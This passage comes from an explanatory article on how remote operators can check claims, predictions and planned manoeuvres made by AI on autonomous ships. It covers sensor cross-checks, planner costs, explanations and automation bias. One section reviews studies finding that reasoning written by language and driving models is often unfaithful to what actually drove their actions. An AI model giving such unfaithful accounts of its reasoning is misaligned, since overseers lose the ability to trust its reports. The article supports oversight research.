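A second AI product may not provide an independent check. *VerifAI* (Stach, Koch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 18 AI-based products for autonomous ships that were on the market or close to it, and all 18 relied on visible-light cameras. Two products from different companies could therefore both fail in the same fog. A thermal image would be a more independent check, as would the vessel type in the other vessel's AIS message, though that vessel's crew enters it themselves. The operator could also radio the vessel to check the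 report.

The operator can accept part of a claim. For example, if the image is too coarse to show whether a boat is fishing, the operator can accept "small vessel", leave "fishing boat" undecided and ask for a zoomed image. It is worth waiting for that image if the answer affects which vessel must give way.

A heat map shows which parts of an image most influenced the software's label. *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* (Murray, Rødseth and colleagues, 2022) suggests such maps as an aid for operators on shore. If the map highlights the wake instead of the hull, the label may be right only by luck. The paper also warns that explanations can make matters worse if operators don't understand them. The label can be wrong even when the map highlights the hull, so a heat map can't replace looking at the vessel.

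### Checking that nothing is there

"No vessels ahead" is the hardest claim to check because it covers a whole area of sea, whereas a reported boat gives the operator one place to look. No single image or echo can prove the claim, although one clear sighting of a vessel would refute it. An empty picture supports it only to the extent that the sensor would have shown a vessel if one had been there.

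This can be put in numbers. Let p be the chance that a small boat is in the area before the operator looks, and q the chance that the radar would show it. Ignoring false echoes, the chance that a boat is there despite an empty radar picture is:

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)]

Suppose that, before the operator checks the radar, there is a 5% chance that a boat is nearby. On a calm day, when the radar would show 95% of such boats, an empty screen lowers that chance to about 0.3%. In rough seas, when the radar would show only 30% of them, an empty screen lowers it only to about 3.6%, so it is weak evidence that no boat is there.

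More radar sweeps don't necessarily help, because a low wooden boat whose echo is too weak to show on one sweep probably won't show on the next nine either. If each sweep instead had an independent 30% chance of showing the boat, all ten would miss it only about 3% of the time. A second kind of sensor helps more, unless the same weather keeps both from detecting the boat.

Operators can test whether a sensor is working by looking for something they know is there. If the chart shows a buoy 2 km ahead and the radar picture has an echo there, the radar is working in that direction at that distance. This doesn't prove that the radar would show a small boat, because many buoys carry reflectors that make their echoes stronger. An echo in the expected place may also come from a different buoy, as happened to the Royal Majesty's chief officer.

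The operator can often accept a narrower claim, such as "no vessel longer than 20 metres within 3 km, except in the radar's blind sector". The ship's software could supply the limits for such a claim by sending a map that shows the area each sensor currently covers and the smallest vessel it should detect there. The operator should leave the claim undecided beyond those limits.

### Choosing which statements to check

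Nobody can run all these checks on every statement from several ships, so the software has to help choose which ones to check. It could send the operator the statements in which the AI has the least confidence. Murray and colleagues, most of them at SINTEF, propose this as a way to get AI approved for ships. Under their proposal, an AI would not have to handle every situation if it could recognise its limits and alert a person in time.

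One method is Monte Carlo dropout. The software runs the same image through a neural network many times, each time with a different random part of the network switched off. If the answers vary widely, uncertainty is high and the software alerts the operator. Some of the variation comes from noise in the data, which more training wouldn't remove. The rest comes from a lack of relevant training examples, a particular problem at sea because collections of labelled ship images are small.

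Murray and colleagues expect uncertainty to be high when an image is far from anything in the training data. They report no experiment to show that this works on ships, and there is a reason for doubt. Many classifiers turn their raw outputs into scores that add up to 1. Suppose a network knows only fishing boats, pleasure craft and buoys, and its camera sees a floating container. If the raw outputs are 6, 2 and 1, the score for "fishing boat" is:

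e⁶ / (e⁶ + e² + e¹) ≈ 0.98

The score means that "fishing boat" fits better than the other two labels, but the label may still fit poorly. Dropout may not expose the mistake, because all the versions of the network learned from the same images and may give the same wrong answer. Confidence can therefore be unreliable in unfamiliar scenes, where the operator needs it most. Nor can it be used to find a boat that the software missed, because there is no detection to score.

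Confidence can still be useful in familiar conditions. SafeNav, an EU-funded project, adjusted the confidence of each detection based on the state of the sea. According to the project's own summary on CORDIS, the EU's website for research results, this reduced false detections, but that doesn't show that the software missed fewer boats.

Disagreement between sensors is in one respect a better trigger for an operator check than low AI confidence, because it can reveal an error even when the AI is confident. If the software reports a vessel with 98% confidence but the radar has no echo where it should have one, the operator should look. Comparing sensors fails when only one covers the object or when two share an error. So it makes sense to combine both triggers, give priority to vessels that will pass close by, and have the operator check a few confident statements at random to learn how often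 they are wrong.

A change of course is another reason to check. Autonomous ships can leave their planned route when they detect a hazard. The University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)* project studied what happens when the hazard isn't real or the system has a fault, because a ship acting on wrong information could cause a collision or be lost. The researchers tested the limits for monitoring ships near the coast, both in simulations and under real conditions, and ran trials with maritime practitioners. They say they validated how operators on shore can detect and diagnose dangerous deviations in time to act. The project summary gives no detection rates or times, so it shows that such a check is possible but not how reliable it is.

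The trials also led the researchers to warn that operators could get the blame for failures they had no meaningful influence over. The researchers want a person to be able to correct the AI's reasoning without taking full control of the ship, for instance by telling it that an echo is only a buoy.

They also call for reliable ways to use information from untrusted sources, such as the public. The grounding of the Royal Majesty shows why this could matter. Almost two hours before it, the crew of a fishing vessel saw a cruise ship where large cruise ships rarely went and tried to reach it by radio. Their report was correct and independent of everything on the ship's bridge, but the position they gave was about 17 miles from where the second officer believed he was, and the NTSB considered it reasonable that he didn't respond.

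## How can a prediction or a planned manoeuvre be checked?

Sensors such as cameras and radar show only where a fishing boat is now, so an operator cannot use them to directly check a prediction of where it will be in ten minutes. If the operator waits for the outcome and the prediction was wrong, it may be too late to act. Before then, the operator can check the position, course and speed used in the prediction, redo the calculation, compare the planned manoeuvre with alternatives, or check how accurate the software's earlier predictions were.

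### Redoing the CPA calculation

The CPA and the time until it depend on two differences. Let r be the other vessel's position minus the ship's position, and w the other vessel's velocity minus the ship's velocity. Each has an east part and a north part. Then:

t = −(r · w) / (w · w)

d = |r + t w|

The dot means multiplying the two east parts, multiplying the two north parts and adding the results. The bars mean the length of what is between them. The time to CPA is t and the distance at CPA is d. If t is negative, the closest point has already passed.

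Suppose another vessel, the target, is 3,000 m east and 3,000 m north of the ship. The ship is heading north and the target west, both at 5 metres per second. Then r = (3,000, 3,000) and w = (−5, −5), so:

t = 30,000 / 50 = 600 seconds

d = |(3,000 − 3,000, 3,000 − 3,000)| = 0 m

The two will collide in ten minutes if neither changes course or speed. But if the target's course is actually 5 degrees further north, w is about (−4.98, −4.56), the time to CPA rises to 627 seconds, and the target crosses ahead of the ship at a distance of about 185 m. If the error is 5 degrees the other way, the target passes astern at about the same distance.

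A few degrees of course can decide whether the software raises an alarm. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a simple system that treats a vessel as a threat only if it is getting closer, its closest point of approach (CPA) is within a set distance, and the time to CPA is positive and below a set limit. With a distance limit of 150 m, the target would be a threat on the first course but not on the second.

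The calculation is a real check only if the operator takes the target's course and speed from another source, such as AIS or the raw radar picture. The operator can mark the target's echo twice on the radar picture and measure the direction from the first mark to the second. Suppose each mark has a standard error of 20 m at right angles to the target's course. The target moves 300 m in one minute, so marks one minute apart give a course with a standard error of about 5.4 degrees, which is as large as the mistake in the example. Waiting five minutes between marks reduces the standard error to about 1.1 degrees, but by then half the time to the collision has passed.

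Tracking software does better than a person marking echoes by hand because it uses every radar sweep, and there can be about 20 a minute. A second tracking program, written by different developers and run on shore on the raw radar data, would probably be a better check than marking echoes by hand.

### Scoring earlier predictions

The software continually makes new predictions, so the operator can test older ones before the CPA. In the example, the software predicts that the target will be 2,970 m away after three minutes. If the target is really heading 5 degrees further north, it will be 3,028 m away instead.

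The radar can reveal that gap only if it is accurate enough. Kufoalor, Wilthil and colleagues set their tracking software to expect a standard error of 20 m in radar distances (*Autonomous COLREGs-Compliant Decision Making using Maritime Radar Tracking and Model Predictive Control*, 2019). After one minute, the gap in the example is 19 m, which an error of that size could easily hide. After three minutes, it is 58 m, almost three standard errors, and about seven minutes remain to act.

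The software could store each vessel's predicted position one, three and five minutes ahead, then show the operator the average error. Scoring position instead of predicted passing distance keeps the ship's own turns from affecting the result. If the error for a vessel grows, the vessel has probably changed course or speed, or its track was wrong from the start.

A good score on past predictions has limited value, because a vessel that has kept its course for ten minutes may turn in the next minute. Predictions based on a false AIS signal that describes a steady course will also score well every time.

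### How a planner chooses a manoeuvre

A planned manoeuvre depends on predictions about the ship as well as the vessels around it. To judge it, an operator needs to know what the planning software compared. One well-documented planner is simulation-based model predictive control (SB-MPC), which Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro, in *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection* (2016), tested in simulations. It works in five steps:

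1. List the candidates. There are 13 changes of course, from 90 degrees to port to 90 degrees to starboard in steps of 15, and four engine commands: keep speed, slow ahead, stop and full reverse. Together they make 52 combinations.
2. Simulate the ship's path under each candidate, allowing for its inertia, its steering, the wind and the current. Extend the other vessels' paths in straight lines at their present speeds.
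3. Work out the cost of each candidate.
4. Send the candidate with the lowest total cost to the autopilot.
5. Start again after about 5 seconds with new sensor data.

The total cost H of a candidate is:

H = max(C × R + κμ) + f + g

- R is the collision risk. It is zero when the other vessel stays outside a set safety distance. Inside that distance, with the usual settings, halving the gap multiplies R by 16, and an event twice as far in the future counts half as much.
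- C grows with the square of the two vessels' relative speed, because a faster collision does more damage.
- μ is 1 if the candidate breaks COLREGs rule 14 (vessels meeting head-on) or rule 15 (crossing vessels), and 0 otherwise. κ (the Greek letter kappa) sets how much a breach costs.
- f is the cost of leaving the planned course and speed or changing the previous command. A turn to port costs more than a turn to starboard.
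- g is the cost of running aground.

"Max" means that the planner counts only the worst moment with the worst vessel.

The table applies this to three candidates for the vessels above, assuming that the ship turns at once and holds its new course. It uses the same settings as Kufoalor and colleagues, with a safety distance of 185 m and the collision rules applying within 1,000 m.

| Candidate | CPA | Collision cost | Cost for breaking rule 15 |
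|---|---|---|---|
| Keep course | 0 m | Yes | Yes |
| Turn 15 degrees to port | 554 m, passing ahead of the target | No | Yes |
| Turn 30 degrees to starboard | 1,098 m, passing astern of the target | No | No |

The planner will choose the turn to starboard if the developers have set a higher penalty for breaking the rule than for making a larger turn. Johansen and colleagues call the choice of these settings critically important, and say that it involves economic, ethical and legal questions as well as technical ones. An operator can't see from the chosen path how the developers weighed a detour against a narrow miss.

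The straight-line prediction is another weak point. According to Johansen and colleagues, it is good enough in many cases but potentially dangerous in some. They address this by repeating the simulations with the other vessel going 1 metre per second faster or slower and its course 3 degrees to either side. In the example, the CPA after the turn to port falls from 554 m to 55 m if the target is 1 metre per second faster. After the turn to starboard, the CPA stays above 700 m in every combination. An operator who sees both ranges can tell that the turn to starboard is safer even if the track is somewhat wrong. The extra simulations also make the planner more cautious, and in one published simulation the ship stopped and waited for the other vessels to pass.

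### Asking why the ship won't do something else

An operator who expected a turn to port needs to know why the ship will turn to starboard instead, not a full account of 52 candidates. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) developed a method for answering such questions from the costs in SB-MPC. They call the answers contrastive explanations because each compares the chosen path with a particular alternative.

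The software compares the chosen path with two others. One is the original route, with no avoiding action. The other is the candidate with the lowest total cost among those that share a particular feature, such as a turn to port or a lower speed. In the study, the researchers chose the feature for each encounter themselves.

The software then looks for the cost on which the chosen path gains most:

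largest gain = the largest value of (cost of the alternative − cost of the chosen path)

It does this separately for each kind of cost. Their version of the planner has seven kinds: collision risk, breaking the COLREGs, abandoning a manoeuvre that follows the COLREGs, departing from the planned speed, departing from the planned course, changing the previous speed and changing the previous course.

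A cost value such as "36.2" would mean little to a navigator, so the software replaces it with a related quantity: the CPA for collision risk, the rule number for the COLREGs, or the size of the change for a change of course. It inserts that quantity into a prewritten sentence, without using a language model.

If the three candidates in the table were the only ones, the explanations might be "CPA of 1,098 m instead of 0 m on the original route" and "follows rule 15, unlike a turn to port". The second leaves out the larger CPA because both turns stay outside the safety distance and their collision costs are equal.

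The explanation has to arrive before the ship turns. The software therefore simulates the encounter in advance, in steps of 5 seconds, and runs the planner at each step. When the planner first departs from the planned course or speed in the simulation, the software produces the explanations for that future moment.

The method gives only reasons for the chosen path. In the example, turning to starboard takes the ship twice as far off course as turning to port, but the software would leave that out because it counts against the choice. An operator looking for mistakes would also want to see the largest cost on which the alternative is better. The planner has already calculated this cost, so it should be easy to add.

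### What four officers thought of the explanations

Jose and colleagues showed the system to four experienced mariners who held, or had held, senior deck officer certificates. Each watched four simulated encounters on video, two with one other vessel and two with several. A map showed the chosen path, an alternative, the original route and the predicted movements of the other vessels, and the explanations appeared beside it. The officers then accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre and rated the explanations from 0 to 10 on six questions.

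They generally found the explanations useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, and they liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that they had enough information to decide. The display lacked a live camera picture and some standard chart and radar tools. The ratings also suggested that the explanations added to the workload.

One officer ignored the explanations in the first encounter because "I could look at the trajectory to understand". Another expected explanations to help when several ships were involved. This suggests that showing the planned path is often enough in a simple encounter, and that the operator should be able to ask for an explanation when the path looks odd. Three of the four officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves.

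The officers accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came in the third encounter, where two vessels approached head-on. Those officers wanted to contact the other vessels and agree on a manoeuvre that would break one of the COLREGs. The planner couldn't make radio calls, so comparing its own candidate manoeuvres could not resolve their objection.

The study is a first test and can't show that the explanations make supervision safer. Four participants are too few, and each saw the explanations in every encounter, so there was no comparison with a plain display. Participants could also pause and rewind the video, which is impossible at sea. The researchers warn that people may rate something highly because it is new. The study did not measure whether officers caught bad manoeuvres, which larger experiments with transparent displays have done.

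The simulated encounters were also easier than real ones. The ship was a nimble 8-metre boat in calm weather, the other vessels moved in straight lines, and there was nothing to run aground on. The planner received the other vessels' exact positions, so officers could disagree with a plan but had no chance to catch one based on a wrong position.

### A risk score for each vessel

SB-MPC has separate cost terms that software can compare, but an AI that learns to steer by trial and error usually does not. *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance* (Yoshioka and Hashimoto, 2024; published in a journal in February 2025) describes an AI of this kind that gives each nearby vessel a separate danger score.

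Their AI has two neural networks. The "actor" picks the rudder angle. The "critic" estimates how good an action will turn out to be, and its estimates train the actor. Normally a critic produces one number for the whole situation, but Yoshioka and Hashimoto split it:

total value = value for reaching the destination + sum of the values for avoiding each vessel

A low value for one vessel means the critic rates it as dangerous. A display can colour each vessel by this value, so the operator can see whether the AI assigns a low risk to a vessel that looks threatening on radar.

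A vessel can be dangerous without being the one that the ship is turning to avoid. The actor therefore also gives each vessel an attention weight, which sets how much that vessel influences the rudder. The weights always add up to 1, so some vessel must receive weight even when none is dangerous. In one simulation, an overtaking ship received almost all the weight after the risk had passed. Yoshioka and Hashimoto multiply the weight by the danger value to get what they call the AI's intention towards that vessel.

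Yoshioka and Hashimoto tested the AI only in simulation, with up to six other ships, and it kept all of them out of a zone around its own ship. They also tried a second measure of intention, the change in the critic's value compared with sailing straight on. In the one encounter where they compared the two measures, the trends differed for about five minutes. They acknowledge that the second measure may not match the AI's actual intention, and say that experts need to help evaluate both.

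The danger score also has a weaker link to the steering than a cost in SB-MPC, which the planner uses to pick the path. In the Osaka model, the critic shapes the actor during training, but the actor then picks the rudder angle without it. The critic could therefore rate a vessel as dangerous even if that vessel has little effect on the actor's choice. The attention weights are used in the decision, so an operator would want to see the attention weight and the critic's rating separately, not just their product.

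Osaka Metropolitan University's press release, *Explainable AI for ship navigation raises trust, decreases human error* (2025), overstates the evidence, since the study measured neither trust nor human error. In the release, Hashimoto says only that he thinks such explanations can earn the trust of maritime workers.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write a fluent reason for a manoeuvre, but that reason may have played no part in the decision. Ships may have this problem too as developers begin to use vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. The research system Semantic Lookout uses a VLM to choose a cautious manoeuvre.

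Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. Some of the most relevant evidence comes from cars. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four driving models that take camera images, write out their reasoning and then produce a path for the car. The researchers kept the images the same but changed the reasoning, for instance by replacing a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with one saying that the way was clear. If the path depends on the written reasoning, it should change too.

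Any rewording can shift the path slightly, so the researchers also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

effect of the meaning = change in path after the edit − change in path after the paraphrase

Changing the meaning of the reasoning had little effect compared with blanking out the cameras, and this held across different models and sets of test scenes.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly linked to the driving. If the words control the car, changing "stop" to "go" should have a drastic effect, as blanking out the cameras does. Most edits to the reasoning would have a small effect by comparison, but even a small effect would show that the words have some influence.

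Researchers also erased from the images the object a model had given as its reason, then ran the model again to see whether its reasoning and path changed. A shipping company could run the same test by erasing a fishing boat from the images. The test takes time and requires access to the model, so it is better suited to use before the ship sails than during an encounter.

One cause may be how the models are built. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, reports that some produce the text and the path from the same image data without using the text to produce the path. Even when a model could use the text, it may learn to produce the path directly from the image because that is easier.

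An operator can still catch some errors by comparing the AI's explanation with its planned path. If the explanation is "turning to starboard" and the path bends to port, something is wrong. A match is much weaker evidence. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) show that a faithful explanation must be consistent with the scene and the action, but a consistent explanation can still be unfaithful. They also compared two versions of a driving model on 200 samples and found that further training often improved the predicted path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

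Faithfulness also differs a lot between models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, added hints to multiple-choice questions for 12 language models. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A good result for one model therefore doesn't guarantee a good result for another, and the study tested models on written questions, not steering decisions.

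A safer design would let a planner such as SB-MPC choose the manoeuvre and use a language model only to put the planner's numbers into words. The operator or a simple program could then compare every number in the text with the planner's log. In related work on cars, *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) turns a rule-based planner's internal record, including its safety checks and scores, into text for training a driving model. The training examples therefore give the planner's real reasons. But the trained model writes its own text, so someone would have to test whether the reasons it gives are still linked to its actions.

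### A true explanation of a false track

An explanation can describe the planner's calculation perfectly and still be wrong about the situation at sea if the planner's input was wrong. Kufoalor and colleagues encountered such an input error in the Trondheim fjord in Norway, where they tested SB-MPC on an 8-metre boat that relied on radar alone to avoid other vessels. In one run, the tracking software produced two tracks for a single tugboat, and the planner treated them as two vessels. One of the tracks appeared as a significant hazard on the boat's path until the software dropped it.

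The boat reacted only slightly when the track disappeared, and no collision followed. But suppose the planner had turned the boat to avoid that track, and software had explained the turn using the planner's scores. The explanation might have read "turning to starboard to keep 185 m from the second vessel". That would have been the planner's real reason, but there was no second vessel. Comparing the turn with other manoeuvres wouldn't have exposed the mistake either, because the planner would have assessed them all using the same false track.

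The operator could have found the error by looking for the second vessel in a camera image. AIS would also have helped, since it showed the tug on one straight course. But the AIS data were sometimes inaccurate during the trials, possibly because of delays, so the researchers didn't treat them as ground truth.

An explanation can also refer to a vessel that has vanished from the radar. If the tracking software loses a vessel it has followed for some time, this planner keeps it in the calculation for a short while and reduces its collision cost:

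weight = 5 / (seconds since the loss)^q

The developers choose q, which is at least 1. With q = 1, the vessel still has a quarter of its original weight after 20 seconds. This also makes a false track persist for a while, so the operator needs the age of the last detection here too.

A planner can account for some of the uncertainty in a track. *On collision risk assessment for autonomous ships using scenario based mpc* (2020) describes a version of SB-MPC that uses the uncertainty in each vessel's position and speed to estimate the probability of a collision. An explanation could include that probability, which would help when a track is a few degrees off. It wouldn't help with the second tugboat, because uncertainty about a vessel's position doesn't include the possibility that the vessel doesn't exist.

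## Do operators notice when the AI is wrong?

The checks described so far protect a ship only if operators carry them out and interpret the results correctly. Some experiments have tested how well people understand what an automated system is doing, and others have measured how often people followed wrong advice.

### Do transparent displays help?

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings by itself. They created 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four levels of transparency, which differed in how much the display showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. In his doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance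 in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe describes how he first studied the way 11 navigators avoid collisions, then developed the displays in workshops with five navigators.

More transparent displays improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload. Complex traffic reduced their awareness and increased their workload at every level of transparency, but navigators with a more transparent display understood the system's reasoning as well in complex traffic as in simple traffic. They took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display also showed its reasoning, so the researchers advise care where time is short.

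These results concern how well navigators understood the system. A navigator can fully understand a plan and still approve it when it is based on a false track. An experiment has to include such errors to test whether people catch them.

The benefits of transparency also vary between systems. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviewed 17 articles and found mixed results on workload. In one experiment workload rose, apparently because participants had more text to read, while in others it stayed the same or fell. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson) reported three experiments on plant operations. Transparency helped in the two where automation controlled single components, but not in the third, where automation carried out whole procedures.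 An AI that detects vessels, plans a course and steers is closer to the automation in the third experiment.

### How often do people follow wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, makes the usual distinction between omission and commission errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't report it, as when an operator overlooks a boat because the software sent no message. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as when an operator approves a turn away from a false track.

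*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) tested commission errors in a simple ship simulation. In the first experiment, 72 psychology students each steered a ship through 40 encounters with one other vessel. After 16 seconds, an aid called Caskade advised them to turn left, turn right or stay on course. They then had 8 seconds to pause the simulation and choose. In 32 encounters they had to turn to avoid a collision, and in 4 of those Caskade recommended the wrong direction. The students knew the aid was imperfect but not how often it was wrong.

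Operators followed the AI's advice to turn in 72% of cases when it was right and 68% when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be chance.

The students seem to have checked the advice against a rule of thumb the researchers had taught them: a ship should normally turn right and pass behind the other vessel. When Caskade correctly advised a right turn, 82% of responses followed it, compared with 61% when it correctly advised a left turn. Such a rule helps people catch some errors, but it also leads them to reject good advice that breaks it and accept bad advice that fits it.

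In the second experiment, with 56 students, Caskade gave wrong advice in 8 of the 32 encounters that required a turn. This time the students did distinguish between good and bad advice, following 75% of the good advice and 57% of the bad. Half of them also saw a confidence score for each recommendation, which made no significant difference. Students who saw the score followed 61% of the wrong advice, and those who didn't followed 51%.

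The scores may have been too similar to be useful. They ranged only from 65% to 80%, although the advice was always right in easy encounters and right about 59% of the time in difficult ones. Students in both groups followed the advice less often in difficult encounters, so they had some sense of when it was unreliable.

In the second experiment, students who followed the wrong advice passed farther from the other ship than those who rejected it (about 57 pixels on the screen, compared with 21). Advice that Caskade's designers counted as wrong was not always dangerous, because they judged a turn by its efficiency and how well it followed the rules as well as by distance. The experiments therefore show how often students accepted a poor recommendation, but not how often they would have prevented a collision.

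### Does experience protect against this?

Trained navigators might do better than psychology students, but evidence from medicine suggests that experience only partly protects people from missing an AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

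| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. All the suggestions were staged for an experiment, so the figures don't measure the error rate in real hospitals.

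An automated aid can improve people's average performance while making its own failures harder for them to spot. In *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, participants with an aid responded correctly to 88.67% of events where the aid made no error, compared with 83.68% for participants without one. But when the aid failed to report something, participants who had it missed events that those without it noticed.

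Those failures become even harder to spot as the aid improves. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected fewer failures when the automation was more reliable. Caskade was wrong in an eighth to a quarter of the encounters that required a turn, while a ship's AI may be wrong once in a thousand. Laboratory detection rates may therefore overstate how often an operator who hasn't seen an error for weeks would notice one.

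### Getting people to check

When the AI is right, an operator who approves its plan without looking makes the same decision as one who examined the radar, so a correct decision doesn't show that the operator checked. Researchers can measure checking directly by listing the data needed to verify a diagnosis and recording which of them a person opens. Someone who opens three of six necessary readings has done half the check, whether or not their decision is correct. An ROC could do the same by logging whether the operator opened the radar sweep and the camera crop before approving a turn. The log would reveal poor checking before it led to an accident, but it couldn't show whether the operator understood the images.

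Practice with an aid's failures helps, but the improvement may be limited to the kind of failure practised. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which 24 people supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults for which no alarm sounded, while the others were only told that failures might occur. The first group later relied less on the alarms and made fewer omission errors. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others did, and were just as likely to accept a wrong one.

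For ships, this suggests that training operators on cases where the AI misses a boat would teach them to search a sea that the AI reports as empty, but perhaps not to question a wrong classification or explanation. Operators should probably practise with errors in every kind of statement the AI makes.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews earlier research and concludes that experts and novices both show automation bias, which neither training nor instructions can prevent. People monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, which is a concern for an operator responsible for several ships.

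Instructions can still reduce the problem. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in recruitment, describes a flight-simulator experiment in which participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than the control group. Crews, however, were as prone to the bias as people working alone, so adding a second operator may achieve little if both look at the same fused picture. It would probably be better for one of them to look at the raw data before seeing the AI's report.

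### Do explanations help people verify an answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps a person check whether the AI's answer is correct. The paper's standard is "complementary performance", meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

They illustrate this with a maze. An AI says that a route exists from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze or take the AI's word for it. If the AI draws the route, the person can confirm the claim by checking that the line crosses no walls, which is much quicker than finding a route. If the line does cross a wall, the explanation is wrong, but there may still be another route.

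Many explanations instead show which inputs influenced the AI. For example, software that judges whether a film review is positive might highlight the words it relied on. Such an explanation can fail in two ways:

- The AI can have a plausible reason and still be wrong. The highlighted words may really be positive, while the rest of the review is scathing.
- The AI can have a bad reason and still be right. A person who rejects the answer because of the reason then makes a mistake.

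The evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 cases, the explanation didn't allow verification and the human-AI team didn't outperform both the person and the AI. In five cases, it did allow verification and the team outperformed both. In the other three, the team did better without a verifiable explanation, but people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence also did better, so the benefit may not have come from the explanation.

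The pattern is striking, but it doesn't prove the argument. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and only five cases were positive. Those five also involved different tasks from most of the negative cases. The positive cases included solving mazes and answering trivia questions, while the negative ones included predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. A future crime can't be looked up, so no explanation could have made those predictions easy to verify.

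*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) provides some of the best counter-evidence. Participants managed several uncrewed vehicles with an AI that recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. The AI's recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Participants performed better as the display became more transparent, and their workload and response times didn't increase. A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, cited by Pharmer and colleagues, also found that transparency greatly improves the accuracy of people working with automation.

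Pharmer and colleagues report another result that favours explaining how a system works. An earlier version of Caskade ignored the collision rules, and students followed 85% of its wrong advice. In the first experiment described above, Caskade took the rules into account and the researchers told the students so. These students followed 68% of the wrong advice and more of the good advice. However, the two results come from separate groups and the aid itself had changed, so the explanation may not have caused the improvement.

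These findings may be compatible with Fok and Weld's. If a display shows which facts the AI used, a person who knows the commander's intent can see that the AI left that intent out. This is a form of verification, even if the designers intended only to show the AI's reasoning. Both sets of results fit the claim that explanations of reasoning help when a person can compare them with something known independently. The broader claim that such explanations don't help seems too strong.

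A camera crop helps the operator verify the fishing boat more than a heat map does. To verify a planned turn, the operator needs the CPA of the alternatives as well as that of the turn itself. Fok and Weld make a similar point about a maze with three exits. They expect that a person checking which exit is nearest would need to see the shortest route to all three.

Verification also doesn't supply the right answer. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right 10% of the time and a person who can always tell when it is right. If the person alone is right 80% of the time, the team's accuracy is:

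0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

If the person alone is right 50% of the time, the team is right 55% of the time. An operator who correctly rejects a track still has to work out what is on the water.

### Why higher trust isn't better error detection

Many studies of explanations ask people how much they trust the system. Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf (2025), in *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust*, reviewed 25 papers on automated cars to see what ship designers could learn from them. Fourteen of the papers measured the effect of explanations on trust:

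| Effect on trust | Studies |
|---|---|
| Significant increase | 5 |
| Significant increase that depended on timing or perceived risk | 2 |
| No statistically significant increase | 6 |
| No effect | 1 |
| Decrease | 0 |

This is moderate evidence that explanations increase trust, but not that they help people detect errors, because trust can rise for wrong statements as well as right ones. Suppose operators accept 80% of true statements and 60% of false ones without explanations, and 95% and 90% with them. Their trust has risen, but they now catch only 10% of the errors instead of 40%. A useful explanation should widen the gap between the two acceptance rates.

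Petersen and colleagues tracked drivers' eyes and found that they monitored the driving less when the car explained its actions, which left them more attention for a second task. That is desirable only if the car needs no supervision. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that drivers who had learned about an automated car's limitations reacted faster and steered more safely when it failed to act. Explaining what a system can't do may therefore help a supervisor more than explanations that make its decisions seem reasonable.

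Trust ratings also predict behaviour imperfectly. In the first experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, the correlation between trust in Caskade and following its advice was 0.45, so trust accounted for only about 20% (0.45²) of the variation in how often students followed the advice. In the second experiment, trust accounted for 35% of the variation with the confidence score and 45% without it.

### What mariners think, and what remains untested

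*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) reports a survey of nautical students and professionals about an AI assistant for avoiding collisions. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch. Participants looked at still images of two scenarios, one simple and one crowded, and described what they would do. They then saw the images again with the assistant's decision and scores showing how much speed and rudder had influenced it.

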